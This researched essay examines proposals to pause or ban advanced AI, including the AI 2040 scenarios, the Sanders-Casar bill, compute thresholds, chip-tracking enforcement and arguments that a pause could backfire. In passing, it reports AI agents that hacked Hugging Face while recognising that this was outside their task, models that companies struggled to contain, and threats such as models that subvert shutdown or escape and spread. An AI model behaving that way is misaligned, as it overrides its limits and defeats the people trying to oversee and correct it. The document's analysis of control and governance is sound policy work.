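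The scenario gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. By August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the estimate had risen from 15% to 18%, while the estimate for an outright race had fallen from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A. Together, these figures, all of them personal judgments, imply about a 15% chance that the plan is adopted and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he does not expect people to solve alignment in time, and he says AIs would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. He recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

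### Plan S and the case for stopping completely

Plan S begins at the same moment in 2029, but the deal bans AI research in all major countries. In the text that *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, the research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows to a tenth of its former pace or less. Kokotajlo acknowledged, in a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, that he gave the plan less detail and no definite outcome. The authors are most sympathetic to a version in which governments stop for several years, work out a safe way forward and then resume, which would make it a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

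The main argument for preferring Plan A to a shutdown is that a deal probably won't last. Alexander notes that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a shutdown collapses, the race resumes with little gained from the delay, whereas if Plan A collapses after a few years, better AIs will already have done useful work on alignment.

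Hidden projects are another reason to hurry. If China has concealed 1.5% of its chips, it would by one calculation need more than a decade to reach a dangerous breakthrough, so a deal that lasts much longer becomes risky. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and governments would need much more intrusive controls to police AI that fits on a university's computers. The dividend also gives voters a reason to support the deal.

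The key question is therefore how long a deal would last. One author estimates a risk of roughly 35% to 40% that it would dissolve or become badly impaired within five years. At a constant annual rate, the risk would reach about 60% over the ten years Plan A takes. He expects better AI to help stabilise the deal, so the later years might be safer. But his estimate is a problem for both Plan A and Plan S.

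Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who wants a shutdown, calling the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. But Soares expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead anyway. He hopes that attempting Plan A would turn up enough bad news to convince leaders to switch to Plan S. Critics who want a shutdown also argue that it requires fewer fine judgments, because under Plan A regulators must repeatedly decide how much more capable AI can safely become, and one serious mistake could be fatal.

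Another critic, in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, asked why governments willing to go this far would not dismantle the chip industry by destroying the most advanced factories, the machines that equip them and many existing chips. The critic estimated that it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train the best AIs again, so a broken deal would no longer start an immediate race. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would matter little while there were many data centres, could give its owner a decisive advantage once they were gone.

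This proposal answers the authors' main objection to Plan S better than a research taboo alone would. It would also cost much more, and the critic conceded that it would cause a huge stock-market crash. The taboo has drawbacks too. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that disapproval could slow research tenfold and expects that doing so would take massive AI-assisted surveillance, which would bring Plan S close to Tegmark's *1984* scenario.

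### Would Plan A hold?

The most serious technical objection comes from Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A deliberately creates an overhang by holding back software while the stock of chips grows, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses Plan A's estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (AIs rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure, about threefold for every tenfold increase. At that rate, the year would shrink to about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, which is still very little time for a government to react.

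The deal then depends on the threat to destroy the chips, and Davidson doubts that leaders would carry it out. Just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, China might leave American data centres alone even after America broke the deal, because America would destroy China's in return. Destroying the chips alone wouldn't be enough either, because robots could soon build new factories and new chips. The factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, and by then they would be most of the physical economy. Davidson would start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. He admits that this has drawbacks, since software leaks more easily to hidden projects and the resulting AIs may be harder to understand. He is still sympathetic to Plan A overall.

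A more ordinary weakness is that somebody has to settle disputes. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. This would be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety checks that rely on studying a model before release. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario includes no procedure for deciding such a case. The critic who proposed dismantling the chip industry described how a similar case might go. An Indian company publishes too little about a new training method, a lenient regulator lets it through, and the American agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they care about a data centre harming fish. By the time anyone complains, rivals have copied the method. The critic doubted that this kind of regulation could slow research more than twofold, and trusted governments more to control physical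 objects such as chips and factories.

The policy researcher Séb Krier objects that the plan gives governments the tools for "deep repression and control", and that the worst horrors of the past came more often from states than from companies. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see into data centres and commandeer companies, and that publishing the research would let everyone else see it too. This is a fair answer about secrecy, but it is weaker on coercion, because a government that can see inside a data centre today cannot yet rely on an international system built to shut data centres down.

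### Other scenarios

MIRI, which also wrote the draft treaty that would forbid large training runs, published a scenario called "Off Switch and Halt" in 2025. In it, governments first build the technical and legal means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work everywhere, which they can do before they agree that a halt is necessary. Later they may halt frontier development and deployment worldwide until researchers have good reason to believe that it is safe to resume, which could take decades. MIRI compared this scenario with a US national project, light regulation, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and judged those three too dangerous. The scenario is closer to an argued outline than to a story, and has no year-by-year account of how people live during the halt.

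In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, included a halt among eight scenarios about AGI and the balance of power. RAND treats it as a possibility that planners should consider, not as a goal. *Europe 2031*, a scenario modelled on *AI 2027*, describes a Europe left without frontier AI of its own. Europe doesn't ban anything, but its position is the nearest equivalent to that of a country that gives up frontier AI while others carry on. However, a region that has merely fallen behind can still buy foreign models, which a country with a wide ban could not do.

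The table compares the imagined bans that have enough detail.

| Imagined ban | Trigger | Width | Who enforces it | Costs shown | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* | A book on the evolution of machines | All inventions of the past 271 years and all new ones | The state | Civil war, half the population dead | Still in force centuries later |
| *I, Robot* | Pressure from unions and religious groups | Robots on Earth, except for research | National governments | The industry turns to space | Computers outside the ban take control |
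| *Dune* | People use machines to enslave others | All thinking machines | Religion | Dependence on a rare drug and on human computers | Still in force after 10,000 years |
| *Star Trek: Picard* | A staged android attack | Synthetic beings | The Federation | Lost research | Lifted after 14 years |
| Plan A | The 2028 election and fear of losing control | All new training at first, then abilities above a ceiling | The US and China, with other countries | Mass unemployment, inspections, limits on robots and growth | Superintelligence in 2040 |
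| Plan S | The same | AI research | All major countries | Few in any detail | Left open |
| Off Switch and Halt | Governments conclude that AI is too dangerous | Frontier development and deployment | An international system built in advance | The benefits of AI, possibly for decades | Lifted once it is safe to resume |

### What a scenario can establish

Kokotajlo calls his method "scenario scrutiny". He told Lawfare that many ambitious plans for AI prove unworkable once somebody writes out the steps involved. Writing *AI 2040* often revealed that two appealing ideas were incompatible, which forced a choice between them. A petition never has to pass this test. A scenario can show that a plan is consistent, or expose a step that its supporters forgot, such as deciding who rules on a disputed training method.

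The scenario cannot show that the plan is likely. Suppose a story needs ten things to go right, each with an 80% chance and independent of the others. The chance that all ten do is about 11%, though every step looks plausible. Krier similarly complains that detail creates a false sense of coherence and blurs the line between what the authors predict and what they want. The authors concede that they blurred this line and say they wish they had done better. Mowshowitz replies that whatever happens will also include unlikely events, so a low probability for one exact story doesn't count against the general approach. He is right if the plan still works when some steps go wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, believes that a partial version of Plan A would still help. But Davidson's argument suggests that a version that builds the data centres but cannot destroy them might be worse than no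 deal.

Kokotajlo himself gives an example of how people misuse such exercises. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers played out their plan, and the player commanding the American side placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese fleet. The officers dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know they were coming. The game exposed a weakness in the plan, but it could not show how likely the Americans were to exploit it.

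Writers can weaken the influence of a single story by offering several that conflict. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, includes a future called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits without any ban and Europe does well with smaller, cheaper models. *AI 2040* has alternative branches, but its main story assumes that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. A reader who expects a plateau would think Plan A imposes inspections and risks a broken deal to prevent a superintelligence that would not have arrived anyway.

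The scenarios also leave out much of the harm a ban would do. *AI 2040* covers the 2030s at length, but has far less on the first months, when all training stops and investors do not know whether it will resume. The critic who proposed dismantling the chip industry guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a crash 30% to 50% as large as dismantling would. Stock-market models of a pause address this question more carefully. The Plan S story ends before anyone loses a job or waits longer for a medicine.

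For a country considering its own ban, the scenario's largest omission is a government that acts alone. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that America could do the right thing and hope that China followed, but that the candidates don't debate this option. He now regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario until the two countries reach a deal. He thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He also thinks that slowing American research would slow China's, because Chinese companies build so heavily on American progress.

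## What would a national ban forbid, and could it be enforced?

A legislature that wanted to act without waiting for a treaty would first have to define what it was forbidding. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar tried to do this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. The bill has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it after the new Congress meets in January 2027.

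### What the bill forbids

The bill bans building or deploying superintelligence, defined as any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The sponsors' earlier definition was wider. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

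The bill's text, quoted in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The ban applies even if a company uses the system only internally. The six listed traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Stan adds that the official section-by-section summary treats a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign.

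The bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Work could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A president hostile to AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty, while one friendly to AI could end it within months by filling the posts quickly and approving undemanding rules.

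The department would have cabinet rank and a board of expert advisers. It would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It may be impossible to be confident that a superintelligence has been destroyed because, as Barnett notes, ordinary training already leaves many copies of a model on many chips.

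People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The domestic ban would not depend on other countries' agreement, but the bill would also make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, work with allies and measures such as export controls.

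### Would it outlaw today's AI?

Reason's main criticism is that the bill would ban AI already in use. Astra is a fair test of this claim, since OpenAI released it the day Sanders announced the bill. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

If Brockman was right, Astra would probably have met the sponsors' first definition, which required only matching human performance. The introduced text requires a system to beat people in most domains, and whether a model does so depends on which people it is compared with. It might beat the average adult at most written tasks and still lose to specialists in their own fields. Nobody has shown that Astra could disempower humanity either. The ban on superintelligence itself therefore probably doesn't cover today's models, although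 a prosecutor could argue otherwise.

The precursor clause, by contrast, may already cover today's models, because a model needs only one of the listed traits. In a September press release, the sponsors wrote that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities. The hacking trait is much harder to dispute, since OpenAI's agents demonstrated it at Hugging Face. The evidence on automating research is less clear. Reason cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, or argue that a model does not "automate" the process while people still direct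 it.

So the charge is true of the precursor clause. Because the clause covers possession, a university could break the law by keeping an open-weight model with serious hacking ability on its own servers. A bill presented as the narrowest kind of ban would then be close to the widest kind, which forbids use as well as development.

Some of this breadth makes sense if the aim is to stop a model before it can help build a more dangerous one. Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, but laws against possessing nerve gas work the same way. The bill's vagueness is harder to defend, because almost any improvement in AI "could lead to" superintelligence, and an engineer who risks prison for recklessness needs to know what the law forbids.

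Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, or AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. The skinny bill would still have to distinguish an AI that designs its own successor from a coding assistant that helps an engineer write training software.

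### Marcus's objection and the sponsors' case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised the AI companies and told the US Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. He nevertheless opposed the bill on the day it was announced, before the full text was available. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years. But he considers a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He also thinks the sponsors neglect the harm AI is already doing and underestimate how hard it is to measure what an AI system can do, which would let authoritarians game the rules.

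Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers continue to build narrow tools, and systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything more capable, they would have to demonstrate "with high assurance" to a competent independent authority that they had enough alignment, control and oversight. This would be a moratorium that gave companies a reason to work on safety. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, only another act of Congress could lift the ban on superintelligence, however safe the technology became.

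In response to the complaint that the risks are hypothetical, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists the July break-in, similar admissions by Anthropic and Meta, and new viruses that people have created with AI. It also says that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and that none has done anything meaningful to back this up. Sanders compared merely slowing down to easing off the accelerator while racing towards a cliff. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said in a statement quoted by Fortune that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

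Marcus's point about acting alone remains unanswered. The sponsors want agreements with other countries, but the prohibitions would apply even without them. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, similarly argues that the bill would sacrifice real benefits for Americans and give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks.

If AI's abilities are as hard to measure as Marcus believes, the independent authority in his alternative will struggle to know when a developer has proved enough. Even so, Aguirre's wording works better than a ban defined by ability when the evidence is unclear, because it stops the more capable system, while a law against systems that beat humans may let it through.

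### Should a law target superintelligence or data centres?

Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). A British law would have much less direct effect on frontier AI than an American one, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The main exception is Google DeepMind, headquartered in London.

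Sanders also introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) in March that would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. A data centre is much easier to define than a superintelligence, and anyone can see it being built.

ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, opposes this approach. Leahy and Alfour argue on its behalf in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that AI companies would pursue superintelligence in other ways. The companies could build data centres abroad or put more money into better algorithms, which would let existing data centres run increasingly powerful models. As an example of what better methods can do, they cite an estimate that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may originally have cost about 43,000 dollars. An equivalent model now costs about 73 dollars to train.

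Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, by which they mean the resources and techniques needed to build it, including chips and today's AI systems. They think a country should ban superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system that nobody can control also threatens the country that builds it. But precursors are useful to armies, scientists and businesses, so a country that gave them up alone would be disarming itself. They propose restricting precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

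This is a sensible way to avoid unilateral sacrifice, but a domestic ban would have little to enforce until a superintelligence exists. A government that restricted large training runs as a precaution would be giving up a precursor unilaterally. By ControlAI's reasoning, the Sanders-Casar bill should ban superintelligence but wait for other countries to commit themselves before adding a precursor clause and a moratorium.

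### Where to set a compute threshold

A compute threshold gives inspectors something to check before a model exists. Existing laws use such thresholds to trigger regulation, not to forbid anything. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley that also defines advanced AI by its training compute. The bill would have the Department of Energy test such systems for dangerous behaviour and would fine companies that did not comply at least 1 million dollars a day.

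The table shows how large an operation each threshold would affect, assuming H100 chips run at half their peak speed for about 230 days.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips needed | What the law or draft does at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1 | Scher and colleagues' draft begins to require approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | 100 | Scher and colleagues' draft forbids anything larger |
| 10²⁵ | 1,000 | The Sanders-Casar moratorium and the EU's extra duties begin |
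| 10²⁶ | 10,000 | California's law begins to apply |
| 10²⁷ | 100,000 | None of these thresholds is this high, but leading models use roughly this much |

David Sacks objected to a 10²⁵-FLOP cutoff on 30 November. He was responding to Amodei's appeal for federal safety legislation, but the Sanders-Casar bill uses the same cutoff. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that is about a hundredth of the compute that leading models use. Sacks argued that rules meant for the most advanced systems would therefore cover smaller developers, who would be less able to absorb the costs than large laboratories.

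Sacks is right that a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would affect more than the largest laboratories. A thousand H100s cost about 31 million dollars at 2025 prices, which many companies can afford. A moratorium would impose fewer compliance costs than the rules he had in mind, but it could protect the leading companies even more if they were allowed to keep selling models trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, because no newcomer could legally train a competitor with even a hundredth of that compute.

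The argument for a low threshold is that one close to the frontier would soon miss dangerous models. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so the hundredfold gap Sacks complains about might last only about one to four years. Scher and colleagues chose a ceiling ten times lower still because they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low, though they concede that negotiators may want different numbers. Their ceiling is below the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

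### How enforcement would work

A threshold only works if the government knows who has enough chips to exceed it. Barnett models his plan on the draft by Scher and colleagues. They wrote it for a coalition of countries, but a single government could begin most of the steps within its borders.

Enforcement starts with finding the chips that companies have already bought. Governments would require owners to report them, then check the reports against sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. Inspectors could also demand access to a site at short notice. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, so most of it should be easy to find. But a small untracked share could be enough for a dangerous training run.

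Owners would then have to move any group of more than 16 H100s into a monitored data centre. This limit fits the draft's lower threshold of 10²² FLOP fairly well, since 16 chips at half speed take about two weeks to reach it. A university group could therefore run small experiments without permission, but would need it for a longer training run.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because only a few factories make them, and those factories rely on a handful of suppliers for high-speed memory and for the lithography machines that print the circuits. A government that can watch the factories can record each chip as it leaves and make sure it goes to a monitored site. Barnett doubts that anyone will soon find a way to make such chips without huge factories.

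Inspectors in the data centres would have to tell training from inference, because people would still be allowed to use existing models. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to do this eventually, but expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. Barnett says these mechanisms have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Until they do, a state that wanted more certainty might demand to see everything that ran on the chips, which would seriously compromise privacy and trade secrets.

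The government would also have to limit research into better methods. Barnett thinks some limits are necessary for any restraint that lasts more than a few months. He would aim them at work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes monitoring less effective. Officials could track leading researchers and regularly interview them about their work. This is more practical than it sounds, because few people can currently advance the frontier, and a secret project that hired many of them would be noticeable. Tracking researchers would become much less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. In the United States, limits on research would also raise free speech questions.

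Scher and colleagues propose export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refuse to take part, and if necessary, action to disrupt the development of superintelligence. They acknowledge that their agreement would cost industry and investors money, give up America's lead, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They think these drawbacks are justified because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely could accept every technical step in the draft and still reject the agreement.

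### What could put a ban out of reach

Governments may decide to stop AI only after they have lost the means to do it. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes 15 ways this could happen. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily each could be reversed.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Operators find ways to defeat the monitoring |
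| Strength of thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute or gain ability by running models for longer | Developers can spread training across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one or releases it; a model that can survive and spread without human help gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power becomes more widely spread, or the US and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against violators lack credibility |

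The five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all involve knowledge or computer files. Governments can, at least in principle, find and move chips, and a new crisis can change politicians' minds. But governments cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm or reliably recall a file that people have copied. The ratings are Barnett's judgments, and some could be wrong. For example, companies' influence may be harder to reverse once much of the economy relies on their products.

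The groups also affect one another. If chips are widely scattered, each improvement in algorithms weakens a ban more, because more people have enough hardware to use it. And if AI could automate research, limits on human researchers would matter much less.

Barnett's plan lets people keep using existing models because he assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. The METR estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and the November reports of unreleased models that companies have struggled to contain make this assumption less secure. Neither shows that a company already has a model able to automate AI research well enough to produce a catastrophically dangerous successor. But if one does, banning training would not be enough, and the government would also have to control inference at that company from the first day.

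There may be no clear warning before restraint becomes impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before somebody trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to begin with measures that do not halt anything:

- Track existing chips, and require new ones to report their location in order to work.
- Use export controls to keep chip manufacturing in a few places.
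- Pay for research into monitoring.
- Make companies report their models' abilities and any incidents, possibly with government inspectors permanently on site.
- Share information with rivals, including the location of major data centres.

The same tools would be useful to a government that only wanted to slow AI or make companies adopt certain safety methods, so it could build them before deciding on a ban. But they have drawbacks. Barnett, for example, would limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and have them rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. This would make the chips easier to find, but it would also give those companies more power over everyone else.

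### What one country can do alone

The United States could stop large training runs on its own territory without anyone else's permission. It could register chips, inspect data centres, protect whistleblowers and prosecute companies that broke the law. Only a small number of well-known firms would be involved, and their largest facilities are impossible to hide. A domestic ban also needs less proof of compliance than an agreement between rivals, because the US government would only have to satisfy itself that American companies were obeying.

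The United States has influence over chips beyond its borders, because American companies design most of the leading ones and Washington can restrict exports. But most of the advanced factories are in Taiwan, much of the high-speed memory comes from South Korea, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. The United States could push these countries to help track new chips, but it could not record every one without their cooperation. Britain has far less influence over the supply chain, so it could do little more than police its own companies and data centres.

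No country can inspect a foreign data centre without consent, or stop its researchers from doing the same work after they move abroad. It also has no authority over the training of foreign open-weight models, which its own citizens could download. Barnett concludes that almost any lasting restraint requires international verification, because a state that slows down alone will face economic and military pressure to resume. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. He doubts today's leaders would accept the same for AI, although they might if they came to see it as the only way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

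## How much safety would the delay buy, and how would a ban end?

A ban can reduce the risk of losing control by stopping anyone from ever building a system too dangerous to contain, or by postponing that system until people know how to control it. The first approach requires no progress in safety research, but the ban has to last. A ban with a 3% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 22% chance of lasting 50 years. If a ban meant to be permanent collapses, it will only have delayed AI development, so even people who want AI stopped for good have reason to care how researchers use the time.

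### What supporters would do with the time

Plan A has the most detailed research programme. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview with Kokotajlo, describes its steps in order. Developers first build defences against AIs they do not fully trust. Independently trained AIs watch one another, and teams of attackers test the defences. Developers then use better data, redesigned training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to make honest, cooperative AIs as able as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, aiming for systems that people can understand or even prove safe.

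Most of that work needs AIs that a ban on going beyond today's level would forbid. People who want a complete halt would rely on human researchers, and Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition.

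Governments would also have time to prepare for mass job losses and to build the monitoring that any later agreement would need. This work depends much less on having stronger models. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as arms control that lets each country gain confidence in its systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

How much a year of research is worth is the hardest number to pin down. The economist Li Gan, of Texas A&M University, builds a model around it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in ability. The chance of catastrophe in a given month is

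(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the danger of running the current model, *k* is the danger per unit of ability gained, *v* is the speed of progress and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down spreads the same gains over more months. That leaves the total danger from training unchanged and adds to the danger from running models, so a delay followed by the same development helps only if *S* grows.

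Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's judgments that AI will go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. On these figures, a one-year pause with ordinary safety research would add about 1.03 to *S*, cutting the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it was and the overall chance of catastrophe to about 40%. If the year produced half as much knowledge, the chance would fall only to just under 60%, and if it produced none, the chance would not fall at all.

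A company could do much better by putting all its computing power into safety first and then repeating the original development. In Gan's scenario, this reduces the risk to 8% with a delay of no more than a year. But if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can both limit the delay to a year and keep the risk close to 1% a month. Nobody has measured this productivity. Amodei argues that a year or two would be valuable and that safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could before. Gan finds this encouraging but too vague for a regulator to base a rule on.

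### How long a threshold holds

A compute threshold delays dangerous models only until better methods let developers build them within the limit. If the frontier uses *G* times as much compute as the limit allows, and better methods cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of *r* each year, a permitted run matches the old frontier after ln *G* / ln *r* years. The table assumes a frontier of 10²⁷ FLOP.

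| Largest run | Times below the frontier | Years at 3× a year | Years at 10× | Years at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the Sanders-Casar cutoff | 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft | 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 16 H100s at half speed for 25 days | 58,000 | 10.0 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The last row matters because MIRI's draft lets people keep 16 chips outside monitored sites. On these assumptions, between three and ten years into a ban, someone could use those chips to secretly train a model as capable as today's best in less than a month. These dates are only for matching today's best models. A model that would have taken ten times more compute than those would become possible 2.1 years later at the slowest rate, or about seven months later at the fastest.

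The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, which covered only the first stage of training. The sixtyfold rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes later training and covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least compute. The subjectively weighted average of these lines is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. MIRI forecast a 20-fold rate for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50. It also warns that such lines rest on a handful of models, and that some have implied absurd rates such as 30,000-fold a year.

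None of these rates comes from a world with a ban, and it is unclear how much a cap would slow the research itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 improvements used in two leading open models and found that developers could still have made half of them if each had been limited to eight H100s. But MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most of the gain came from a few improvements that work better at larger scale. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer kept below a threshold would miss the larger gains above it.

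The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counted improvements while MIT FutureTech measured their size. Together they suggest that past rates overstate how fast a threshold would erode. However, distillation, training a small model on a larger one's output, could speed up that erosion. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute. If a ban leaves frontier models in use, developers can keep training smaller models on their output.

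As long as people still do most of the research, limits on research could lengthen the delay more than a lower threshold would. If they halved the pace of progress, every figure in the table would double. Lowering the threshold tenfold adds 2.1 years at the slowest rate and only seven months at the fastest.

### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the best-known case for this in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Part of the argument is that a pause would create an overhang of unused computing power. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, making it 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times after twenty. If a government lifted a pause all at once, developers could use the whole increase immediately, and AI might leap ahead before anyone could correct its mistakes. Belrose attributed almost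 all the risk of catastrophe to such leaps. McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that cheap hardware would also let more groups build a superintelligence, including groups that cannot afford a safety team.

A government could raise the threshold in steps, restrict chip production too, or control how companies use the extra chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Belrose doubted that politicians would manage a careful exit, and nothing since 2023 has settled whether they would. But the argument also assumed that AI would advance gradually if there were no pause. That assumption looks weaker now that AI is speeding up AI research, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. AI might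 now advance suddenly even without a pause, though an overhang could still make a sudden advance worse.

Belrose also argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on. Before 2020 they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in Belrose's view they produced mostly misleading theory. A pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align quite well. If development paused now, they could study much stronger models that misbehave in more revealing ways, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face while recognising that this was outside their task. Studying these models could occupy researchers for years, though it may not reveal problems that appear only in more capable systems.

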